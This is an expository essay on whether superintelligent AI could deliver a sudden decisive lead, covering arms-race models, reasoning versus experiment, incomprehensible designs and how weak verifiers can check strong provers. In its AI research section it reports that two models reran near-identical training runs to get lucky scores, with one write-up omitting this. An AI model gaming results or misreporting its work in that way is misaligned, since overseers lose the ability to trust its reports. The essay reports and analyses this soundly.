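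The economist Robin Hanson doubts that anyone would gain such an advantage suddenly. In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, a review of Tegmark's book about the future of AI, he argues that technology has mostly improved gradually and that leading teams have usually been only modestly ahead of their rivals. Even a decisive weapon may not bring lasting control. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, but the Soviet Union then built its own. Mitre gives this view some support, saying that in the history of military innovation, adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first.

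Tegmark expects the technologies of two advanced civilisations to level off at the same physical limits long before the civilisations meet, so neither could easily conquer the other. This is less reassuring for rivals on Earth, because they may compete for decades before either gets near those limits.

Hanson's evidence also comes from a time when technology advanced at human speed. If AI compressed a century of progress into a decade, a country one year ahead would have a lead equal to ten years of ordinary progress. An air force from 1935 would have had little chance against one from 1945, which had jets, radar and the atomic bomb. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar point about economies whose growth keeps accelerating. In their example, an economy's size at time t is e^(t²), and a rival is one unit of time ahead. The ratio between the two is

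e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1),

which is about 20 when t = 1 and about 150 when t = 2. The lead in time never changes, but the lead in size keeps growing. The crucial questions are therefore how fast progress becomes and how quickly rivals can copy it, neither of which follows from the laws of physics.

Governments may act on the fear of a wonder weapon even if no such weapon is possible. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China as a game in which cooperation brings the most economic growth, but each side's safest choice is to sabotage the other. Later versions of the model add wonder weapons and pre-emptive strikes.

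Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States stop treating victory in the race to AGI as essential. They attribute the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that whoever reaches AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They would instead make the country's AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against an opponent's AI-enabled forces, so that the country could survive being second. Mitre wants the government to search for paths to a wonder weapon and to plan for China finding one first. The two proposals are compatible, but a rival that learned of the search might decide it had to hurry.

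## How far reasoning can replace experiment

A country could gain a decisive lead much more suddenly if its AI could design a working weapon without measuring anything or testing prototypes. Writers on AI disagree about how far a superintelligence could replace experiments with reasoning.

### Three frames of a falling apple

In his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One day the stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in what looks like a coded message. The flickering stops after a month and a half, with about 4.2 million signals sent. The signals form a grid, somewhat like a picture, and more grids follow at ten-year intervals. By studying them, people work out much of the physics of the universe the message comes from.

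Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein made very poor use of his evidence. He writes that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It would be taking the theory seriously, though it might still consider Newton's more likely.

The argument relies on how much one could in principle learn from data. On average, one binary digit, or bit, can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so 20 perfectly informative bits could single out one theory among a million. If the laws of physics fit into a computer program of 8,000 bits (an invented figure), then 8,000 perfectly informative bits could identify them. A single webcam frame contains millions of bits, though Yudkowsky concedes that repeated or irrelevant ones reveal nothing new. But he thinks people who mention a limit on what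 data can reveal wrongly assume that it must be close to what human scientists achieve.

The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). The main objection is that many theories fit the same few frames. The apple may speed up because masses attract each other, because the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, or because the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. If A and B are two theories and D is the data, then

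P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

When both theories predict the same frames, the ratio in the first square brackets is 1, so seeing the frames doesn't change the odds between the theories. More computing power doesn't change this. The machine can only favour the simpler theory, and titotal argues that the simpler theory is the wrong one here. Newton's theory requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times heavier than the apple, and the rival theories don't.

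Watching two apples would not reveal the gravity between them. If two 100-gram apples floated half a metre apart in empty space, their gravity would move each of them by just over a millionth of a millimetre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error, which does not affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. Astronomers did it using a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century and photographs of stars near the sun during an eclipse.

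Commenters suggested that the machine could learn more from the colours in the picture than from the fall. titotal answered that it could not interpret the light from a hot object without knowing what temperature is, but a mind that considers every hypothesis could also think of temperature. A stronger reply is that titotal's pictures of an apple and some grass were generated by software that contained neither theory of gravity, so a machine that confidently deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world in the pictures.

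The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. titotal attacks the idea that the machine would find Newton's theory highly probable and Einstein's fairly probable. Yudkowsky wrote only that Einstein's would be under consideration. This is easier to defend, because a system that searched through every short program would eventually find general relativity. But it would also find the rival theories, and it could not safely build anything that depended on the answer until it knew which theory was true.

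Yudkowsky's story also contains more experiment than its moral suggests. People have to substantially revise their theory, which they had based on the first two grids, when they see the third. Much later they gain access to the senders' scientific papers, "learning far more from their experiments than they had", and then trick the senders' laboratories into making things for them. A superintelligence on Earth could similarly learn from a great many human papers. titotal accepts that a real AI would have far more information than two pictures, and that it could find the laws of physics much faster than people did if given the same information they had.

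### What the atomic bomb took

H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, when nobody knew of a process that could power one. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed hopes of using atomic energy as "moonshine", according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history of the American bomb programme.

Better reasoning could have saved some time at this stage. Enrico Fermi split uranium nuclei in 1934 without realising it. Some scientists noticed that the products resembled lighter elements, but chemists did not establish that they were until December 1938. A superintelligence with Fermi's results might have guessed four years earlier that the nuclei had split, and proposed the chemical test to confirm it.

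By 1939 physicists knew that splitting uranium released energy and neutrons, which might split further nuclei in a chain reaction, but they did not know which kind of uranium could sustain one. Fermi guessed the common kind, uranium-238. In March 1940, experiments with slow neutrons showed that it was uranium-235, which makes up only one in 140 atoms of natural uranium. A bomb needed fast neutrons, and Gosling explains that scientists could not test those properly without enriched samples, which nobody had.

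In the same year, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. They got 0.6 kilograms. The correct figure for a plain sphere is 46 kilograms (Mark Chadwick, *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, 2021). They had estimated the constant for how readily fast neutrons split the nucleus at 10 units instead of 1.2.

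This mistake was avoidable. An American measurement published in 1939 implied a value of about 0.4, and theory suggested that it should not exceed about 1.7. James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, noticed the conflict and started a programme of measurements in Liverpool. A superintelligence would presumably have noticed too, but it would still have been left with a fourfold range of possible values. A powerful enough computer could in principle calculate such constants from the laws that Carroll calls the Core Theory, but physicists still rely on measurements for them.

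In 1941 James Chadwick told American visitors that an explosive reaction was 99 per cent likely to work if someone could supply pure uranium-235. Most of the remaining effort went into producing the material. The United States built enormous factories to separate uranium-235 and reactors to make plutonium, a possible alternative. In 1942 the largest purified sample of plutonium weighed about two millionths of a gram.

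The laboratory at Los Alamos opened in 1943. Its scientists took apart four university particle accelerators, reassembled them in New Mexico and measured the important constants on tiny samples. According to Mark Chadwick, uncertainties that had often exceeded 25 to 50 per cent fell to between 5 and 10 per cent by 1945. Estimates of the amount of material needed rose and fell sharply, as did the scientists' morale. Enough material for direct tests began to arrive only in late 1944.

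Scientists were surprised to find that plutonium contained an isotope that splits without being hit by a neutron. This ruled out the simpler type of bomb, as the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *"Fat Man" Atomic Bomb* explains. They had to develop a much harder design, which they tested on 16 July 1945. The test released as much energy as 21,000 tons of TNT, according to the National WWII Museum's *'Destroyer of Worlds'*.

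The Trinity test in July 1945 came 31 years after Wells's novel and a little over six and a half years after the discovery of fission. Yet the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima three weeks later had never had a full test. Its designers relied on reasoning instead because its mechanism was simpler and they had spent years carefully measuring its parts and materials in smaller experiments.

### More ideas than experiments

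AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and software, where a computer can check an answer within minutes. Elsewhere it produces ideas much faster than anyone can test them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how the microbiologist José Penadés asked the company's Co-Scientist system how some bacteria spread antibiotic resistance. His team had spent most of a decade finding the answer and had not yet published it. In two days the system returned five possible explanations and ranked the team's own first. Having that explanation at the start would have saved Penadés years, but he could tell it was correct only because his team had already done the experiments.

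Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States. They estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they spent on more research. However, 41 per cent of the scientists reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses, while about 25 per cent reported a smaller one. About 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection.

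Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, adds that 46 per cent of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Hall also warns that the researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. A longer list of untested ideas doesn't necessarily mean that research has slowed. Someone who used to think of ten ideas a year and test eight, and now thinks of fifty and tests ten, has a bigger backlog but is learning faster.

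Advice from AI does not necessarily make people competent in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 novices, in which some could use AI models and the others had only the internet. About 5 per cent of those with AI and 7 per cent of those without it completed a core set of laboratory tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. A further analysis suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the margin of error ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have helped or slightly hindered. The models in the trial are now well over a year old, and novices may be less able than experts to use good advice.

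Present AI systems also fall short in research that needs no physical experiments, such as research on AI itself, where experiments run on computers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours each of graphics-processor time to invent a new way of training AI. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but it slowed training. At equal training times it achieved 15 per cent. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

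Both models repeated almost identical training runs until they got better scores by chance. Sol's write-up did not mention this, and Fable 5's mentioned it only in passing. Two newer models that probably had the human method in their training data also fell short of it, so the difficulty was partly in carrying out an idea, not just in coming up with it. Kirgis and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from two case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

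These results may soon be out of date. Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the relevant abilities were also becoming harder to measure. A superintelligence would by definition not have such weaknesses, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow.

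### Materials and fusion

In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of them. But Understanding AI's *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype* reports that materials scientists who analysed the compounds found them "mostly junk" and suggested that the work contained no new materials. Google DeepMind now describes the best candidates from its AI agents as leads. If an agent proposes a promising catalyst, someone still has to make it and measure what it does.

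Predictions of which proteins will stick to a chosen target have done much better in the laboratory. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude designed working proteins for 14 of 15 targets, although only 22 to 35 per cent of individual designs worked. If each design has an independent 22 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten works is 1 − 0.78¹⁰, or about 92 per cent. A designer can therefore be very useful even if most of its designs fail, as long as tests are cheap and can run in parallel, but fusion plants are too expensive to test this way.

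Fusion researchers rely heavily on simulation. In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained an AI controller on a simulated tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds extremely hot gas in place with magnets. The controller then worked on a real tokamak in Lausanne. Google DeepMind has since partnered with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company that is building a larger machine.

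Such simulations are accurate because of decades of earlier experiments, and they are less reliable where data are missing. A fusion power plant's inner wall would have to withstand years of bombardment by neutrons, and no existing neutron source can fully reproduce those conditions. A superintelligence might predict which alloys would last longest, but its owners would probably want to test a few before spending billions on a plant. Google DeepMind says some of its researchers have tried to identify the new datasets fusion research most needs, but they still relied on human experts to do it.

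### A ten-year project

Suppose an invention takes ten years, of which five go on thinking and five on physical work. Thinking here includes reading, calculating, designing and writing. If AI makes all of it instant, five years remain, and the project goes only twice as fast. In general, if p is the share of the time that physical work takes and AI makes the thinking s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

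1 / [p + (1 − p)/s].

The overall speedup can never exceed 1/p, however large s becomes. If p is one half, thinking a thousand times faster makes the project 1.998 times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress in a decade requires a tenfold speedup, so physical work would have to take up no more than a tenth of the original time, or become much faster too.

The share of research time that physical work takes differs greatly between fields. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) includes scenarios for how much AI could increase scientific output. According to the news site Radar Digital (2026), present technology could roughly double output in computational fields, and the largest estimated gain was a factor of 16. By the simple formula above, a factor of 16 would mean that physical work takes about 6 per cent of the time, which is plausible for statistics but not for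 biology or chemistry, where laboratory work limits the gains.

AI might also shorten the five years of physical work. The table shows what would happen to the imaginary project if AI sped up both halves.

| Thinking | Physical work | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| As now | As now | 10 years |
| Ten times faster | As now | 5.5 years |
| Instant | As now | 5 years |
| Instant | Half as many experiments | 2.5 years |
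| Instant | Half as many, four at a time | 7.5 months |

Choosing experiments better could greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely explanations for something, and each experiment gives a yes or a no. Testing the explanations one by one would take about 500 experiments on average. If each experiment could rule out half of the remaining explanations, ten would be enough. No intelligence could reliably find the right explanation with fewer, because each answer gives at most one bit of information, the same limit that Yudkowsky cites.

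There is some evidence that AI can already choose promising drugs to test. Google DeepMind describes a search for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher, picked two candidates from his own knowledge, and neither helped in tests on human liver cells. Google DeepMind's AI system, Co-Scientist, picked three, and two worked. Five drugs are too few to prove much, but even modestly better guesses could prevent many failed experiments.

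Running experiments in parallel could save even more time. If each of the ten experiments took six months, doing them in sequence would take five years. But if the explanations were numbered in binary, and each experiment could reveal one digit of the right number, all ten could run at once and finish in six months. Real experiments seldom divide the possibilities so neatly. Often the result of one determines what the next should be, as when the impurity in plutonium forced Los Alamos to start on another design.

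Robots could run many more experiments, day and night. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories are still mostly limited to certain chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories are also very expensive. Better robots would presumably remove many of these limits, but Google DeepMind points out that automation cannot speed up cells or chemical reactions. Engineers can sometimes age a material faster by treating it more harshly, but they have to assume that this causes the same damage as normal ageing.

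Simulation can replace experiments where scientists know the relevant laws, can measure the starting conditions and have enough computing power. After the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, it maintained its arsenal for decades with the help of simulations, which drew on data from more than a thousand earlier explosions. A superintelligence could probably simulate much more than people can, and with less data, but for a fundamentally new device it would have no such record to check its simulations against.

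These limits affect energy sources more than some weapons. An AI system can look for flaws in a program by attacking a copy of it thousands of times a day, with almost no physical work. A new type of power plant needs materials, a building site and years of operation before anyone knows how well it lasts. If AI becomes much better at invention, new cyber weapons will probably arrive long before new types of power plant.

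## What it means for a design to be beyond human comprehension

Testing can show that a device works without showing why. An engineer could run a power plant for years on a design that nobody could explain, and a general could fire a weapon of that kind. People who call a design "beyond human comprehension" may mean any of four things:

1. No human would have thought of it.
2. No one person can hold all of it in mind.
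3. No one understands it yet.
4. No human could ever understand it, whatever help they got.

The strong claim needs number 4. Most real examples turn out to be something weaker.

### A move no human would have played

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to professional commentators. Players normally put their early stones on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo put this one on the fifth, which let Lee secure the territory between it and the edge. Part of AlphaGo had learned from human games how likely a person was to play each move, and it estimated the chance of this one at about 1 in 10,000. Lee thought for more than ten minutes before replying,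 and he lost the game.

Professionals could explain the move soon afterwards. It gave up territory at the edge in return for influence over the centre, where the stone later supported others. Go players already knew about this kind of exchange but had underrated it so far from the edge. They have since learned a good deal from such programs. Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 and found that people played better and tried more new moves once superhuman programs existed. Some of the improvement may come from memorised openings rather than understanding. Still, the figure of 1 in 10,000 measured people's playing habits, not what they could understand.

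### Circuits that worked before anyone could explain them

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used artificial evolution to design a circuit that could distinguish a low tone from a high one. He used only 100 cells of a chip that a computer could rewire. The computer began with random wirings and tested each on the real chip. It kept those that separated the tones best, then mixed and altered them to make the next generation. After a few thousand generations the circuit worked almost perfectly, although it had no clock, which engineers would normally use to time a signal.

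Thompson then found that the circuit worked less well when he disabled certain cells that had no connection to the output. It also did worse on another part of the chip or outside a narrow range of temperatures. The circuit relied on physical effects that he had not intended and that designers of digital chips try to suppress. In 1999 he and Paul Layzell explained much of how it told the tones apart, though some physical details remained unclear. The process that designed the circuit had no intelligence, so a puzzling design need not be the work of a superior mind.

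In 2024, Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University reported using AI to design the small metal structures that guide and filter signals in wireless chips. Engineers usually build these structures from shapes they have formulas for, such as lines and loops. Sengupta's group instead divided the area into small squares, each either metal or empty. Even a grid of 20 by 20 squares would allow 2⁴⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10¹²⁰. The group trained an AI model on simulations to predict almost instantly how a pattern would handle signals, and a search program used these predictions to find good patterns. The patterns it found looked random. Sengupta said that people could not really understand them, but that they could work better than conventional designs.

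Engineers understand the physics of these chips. They can calculate how any metal shape affects a radio signal from equations that James Clerk Maxwell published in the 1860s, so they can work out what would happen if they removed a square or changed the frequency. Comprehending a design also means being able to explain why its pattern works and a similar one does not. That is much harder, and there may be no short explanation, because the effect depends on hundreds of squares at once.

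### Proofs that nobody has digested

Mathematics offers the richest evidence, because a computer can confirm that a proof is correct before anyone understands it. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one straight line. If so, the prime numbers are distributed about as evenly as anyone could hope. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in that language, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

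Volunteers certified the proof within a day. Their announcement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), expresses full confidence in the proof and leaves the explanation of its new ideas to future work. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true", said the number theorist Kevin Buzzard (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026). Alpöge had published a short outline of the argument, but experts could not make sense of it. One told Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch, *Transformation*, that it read "like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean version made it worth taking seriously.

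The length of a first draft is a poor guide to how much there is to understand. Reading the 17 million lines at five seconds each, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take about 12 years. Alpöge had said that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted this was a joke, that the real figure was about 60,000, and that most of it was probably unnecessary. By 25 November, a team at Anthropic had cut the code to about 76,000 lines, according to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a record of the checks kept by the number theorist Michael Rubinstein. Reading that version at the same pace would take 13 days. However, the team used Claude to shorten the code, so the shorter version doesn't prove that any person understands the argument.

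People do understand parts of the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides it into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that follow from it. The estimate limits how far certain sums over prime numbers can rise within long stretches of the number line. A zero to the right of the critical line would affect those sums in a way the estimate rules out, and a known symmetry then excludes zeros to the left. The reason the estimate holds remains obscure. Rubinstein's own 265-page draft guide reduces the central inequality to thirteen simpler statements but proves none of them outright.

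The proof also seems to use mathematics that people already had. Zador, who is not a mathematician, writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that it needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Few people could know all of that well, which makes the proof hard for any individual but not obviously for a group. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear one of them talk about it.

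People have understood several other AI proofs much better. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two conjectures about how fast computers can solve certain problems. One of the problems is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Most researchers had believed that this takes about n² steps for n numbers, but the new method takes about n^1.9992. Going by the exponents alone, it would save about 1 per cent on a list of a million numbers, so its importance is theoretical. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. Strengthening a proof usually requires knowing which steps can be improved, so it is better evidence of comprehension than agreeing that the proof is correct.

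In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent, and two Anthropic mathematicians restated the proof concisely for experts. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts also worked through an AI proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis.

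In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao ranks three AI-assisted results from the same day by how far people have digested them. The first, on an idealised fluid without friction, has a proof that people can read. The second, on a fluid with friction, has a paper with a clear strategy, but the paper needs proper writing up. The Riemann proof comes last. Tao expects digesting it to take some time, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres also cites, expects it to take years. Neither suggests that it is impossible.

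### Whether understanding is the point

In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Tao, argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solving famous problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. The proxy worked well as long as nobody could find a proof without learning something. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving academic credit for a "motivated explanation", much as mathematicians have done for proofs.

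Tao (2026) had also warned that a mostly AI-generated solution could appear in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". A famous problem attracts people who invent new methods while trying to solve it, and fewer may try once a machine has solved it. If that happened often, people might never work through many results they could have understood.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight, and that the Lean code therefore does not count as one. Mathematicians may want to use the word that way, but this does not affect whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. Similarly, a new weapon could still be harmful if its owners could not explain it.

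### Whether anything is permanently out of reach

The physicist David Deutsch denies that any design could remain beyond human comprehension forever. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues roughly that a brain, like any general-purpose computer, can run any program that another computer can run, given enough time and memory. Whatever a superior mind does when it understands something is also a program. He concludes that such a mind could surpass people only in speed and memory, and that people can make up for both with notes, computers and better technology. He thinks believing in an explanation permanently closed to people is much the same as believing in the supernatural.

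His argument depends largely on his premise about time and memory. Someone who lives to 80 is awake for about 1.7 billion seconds, so they could not follow an explanation with two billion necessary steps, even at one a second. A team could divide the work, but no member would have followed all of it. Summaries help when a design has a suitable structure. If each idea sums up ten simpler ones, ten levels can cover two billion steps, and a reader can trace any single line of explanation from top to bottom in ten moves. A radio chip whose behaviour depends on every square at once may not divide up like this.

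The length of a formal proof also doesn't settle whether people can understand why its conclusion is true. One example is the sentence "This sentence has no proof shorter than a trillion symbols," where proofs must follow some fixed set of rules. If it had a shorter proof, the rules would have proved something false. So if the rules are sound, the sentence is true, and a machine could prove it within those rules only by a very long search through all the shorter candidates. No one could read that proof, but a reader can see why the sentence is true from the few lines above, because reasoning about the rules is much quicker here than reasoning within them. Other long proofs may have no such shortcut.

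Running a program is also probably not the same as understanding it. With enough paper, a patient person could carry out every calculation of a chess program by hand and play brilliantly without knowing why any of the moves was good. Deutsch could answer that the person should run whatever program produces the understanding. But if that program needs more memory than a brain has, part of it must run on paper or a computer, and it is unclear whether the person would understand. His argument gives a good reason to doubt that there are whole kinds of explanation people can never understand, but it does not show that any person could get through every explanation.

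The philosopher Colin McGinn takes the opposite view. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if it can't form the concepts needed to understand that property. A monkey's mind is closed to electrons, for example. McGinn argued that human minds are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness, even though that property is natural. Critics such as Daniel Dennett replied that a monkey can't understand questions about electrons, whereas people can state the problem of consciousness. McGinn's defenders can say that people may understand a question without being able to understand its answer.

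Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, a reactor differs because people can measure its parts and, if Carroll is right, already know the basic laws that govern them. A reactor would be closed to human minds only if understanding it required some higher-level idea that no one could form or learn. That is conceivable, but nobody has produced an example, and the chimpanzee that can't understand skyscrapers only illustrates the possibility.

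Roman Yampolskiy argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that advanced AI systems could not accurately explain some of their decisions, and that people would not understand some of the explanations they could give. His *On Controllability of AI* (2020) defines a decision as unexplainable if no explanation of it is "both 100% accurate and comprehensible", and as incomprehensible if no human can completely understand any fully accurate explanation of it.

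Suppose a bank's model weighs 200 facts about each loan applicant. The bank could explain a decision accurately by handing over the whole model, but the applicant couldn't follow it. Listing only the three most important facts would make the explanation understandable but incomplete. Yampolskiy is probably right that, for some decisions, no explanation is both complete and understandable.

However, Yampolskiy's standard for comprehension is far higher than the usual one. An engineer who cannot describe every crystal in a steel bridge may still know why it stands and what load would break it. Decisions can therefore be incomprehensible in Yampolskiy's sense even when people understand them well enough for any practical purpose. But a simplified explanation may leave out the one detail that matters. The unconnected cells in Thompson's circuit, for example, would have looked useless on a wiring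 diagram. Torres also reports a mathematical case, in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on fluid flow did not correspond to the written proof. A reader could therefore have understood one argument while the computer had checked another.

*On Controllability of AI* also suggests measuring an algorithm's complexity by the minimum intelligence needed "to design an algorithm or to understand it". The two amounts can be very different. Understanding a design usually takes less intelligence than creating it, as with the transistor, but Thompson's circuit took more intelligence to explain than to evolve.

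### Knowing the destination but not the route

People can sometimes predict what a superintelligence's inventions will achieve, even if they can't predict the inventions themselves. Gizmodo quotes an example from Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives him to the airport through a city that Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive at the airport.

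Chess ratings make the same point with numbers. If a player's rating is D points higher than her opponent's, her expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A chess player rated 400 points above her opponent has an expected score of 0.91, and with a lead of 800 points it is 0.99. The ratings are calculated only from past results, not from her moves. A spectator who could guess each move correctly half the time would have about a one in a trillion chance of guessing all 40 moves in a game. The result is easier to predict because many different sequences of moves lead to a win, and she chooses each move to try to win, whatever her opponent does.

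Such a prediction requires knowing what the player wants and how strong she is. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a Go program that could normally beat top professionals, after another program had found a weakness in its play. Ratings based on ordinary games didn't reflect this weakness. People can also underestimate a machine. Zador recalls that in October 2026, five weeks before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, Tao said on a podcast that AI still couldn't touch the problem and guessed that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050.

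Inventions are harder to foresee than chess results because nobody has a list of the possible options. If a superintelligence set out to make electricity cheaper, an observer could reasonably expect it to succeed if physics and the available materials allowed. The observer could also be sure that no heat engine it designed, however strange, would exceed the thermodynamic limit on efficiency. But a defender deciding what to build gains little from knowing that a much more capable enemy would probably find some way to win a war. Even someone who is sure that a system will reach its goal still doesn't know whether it will take dangerous risks along the way.

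## Checking a design that no one understands

Verifying a design means establishing that it has a stated property, which does not require knowing why it has that property. For example, someone who can only multiply can check a brilliant mathematician's work in splitting a number into its prime factors.

Suppose a machine reports that 1,022,117 equals 1,009 × 1,013. Finding these factors by trying each prime number in turn takes 169 divisions, but checking them takes one multiplication. The gap is much wider for larger numbers. Multiplying two 300-digit primes by the school method takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications, which a laptop does in a fraction of a second, but there are more than 10²⁹⁷ primes of up to 300 digits to try. Cleverer methods need far fewer steps, though no published one could find the factors on today's computers in a reasonable time. The check works equally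 well however the machine found the factors.

Factoring belongs to a class of problems called NP. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, which means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If the question is whether 500 trains can share a network without any two needing the same track at once, a working timetable is a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that finding certificates is sometimes much harder than checking them, but nobody has proved it.

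Certificates are easiest to give for claims that something exists. An engineer can show that some wind would bring down a bridge by specifying that wind. The claim that no wind would bring it down has no obvious certificate, because it covers every possible wind, and most safety claims are like this.

### Questioning a stronger mind

Interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s, extend what a weak verifier can check by letting it question a strong prover. Suppose Brandt is colour-blind, and his sister tells him that two socks, which look identical to him, are red and green. He shows her one in each hand, puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asks her whether he did. She can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but can only guess if they don't, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times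 in a row is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers Brandt can be almost certain that the socks differ, although he still can't see any difference.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved that this kind of questioning can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe. One such problem is whether a player can force a win within a set number of moves in a complicated board game. The verifier, which could never follow every line of play, turns the problem into algebra and asks the prover about values it picks at random. A false claim would almost certainly lead to a contradiction.

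Shamir's theorem holds even if the prover is dishonest, and however intelligent it is, so it would hold for a superintelligence. It assumes that the verifier calculates correctly, that the prover can't foresee the verifier's random choices, and that the prover can work out the answers. The most restrictive assumption for engineering is that the question is an exact mathematical one, because someone would first have to turn a question like "Is this reactor safe?" into that form.

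### How a formal proof works

A proof can cover infinitely many cases, but testing cannot. Someone who has confirmed that n² + n is even for the first billion whole numbers still has infinitely many left to check. But n² + n = n(n + 1), which is the product of two consecutive whole numbers. One of them must be even, so the product is always even.

Applying the same idea to a program or a machine takes four steps:

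1. Someone writes a specification, which is the exact statement of the property to check.
2. Someone describes the design and its surroundings in a formal language. This description is the model.
3. A person or an AI system writes a proof that the design in the model meets the specification, in a language such as Lean or Rocq.
4. A small program, the checker, compares every step of the proof with a fixed list of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks them.

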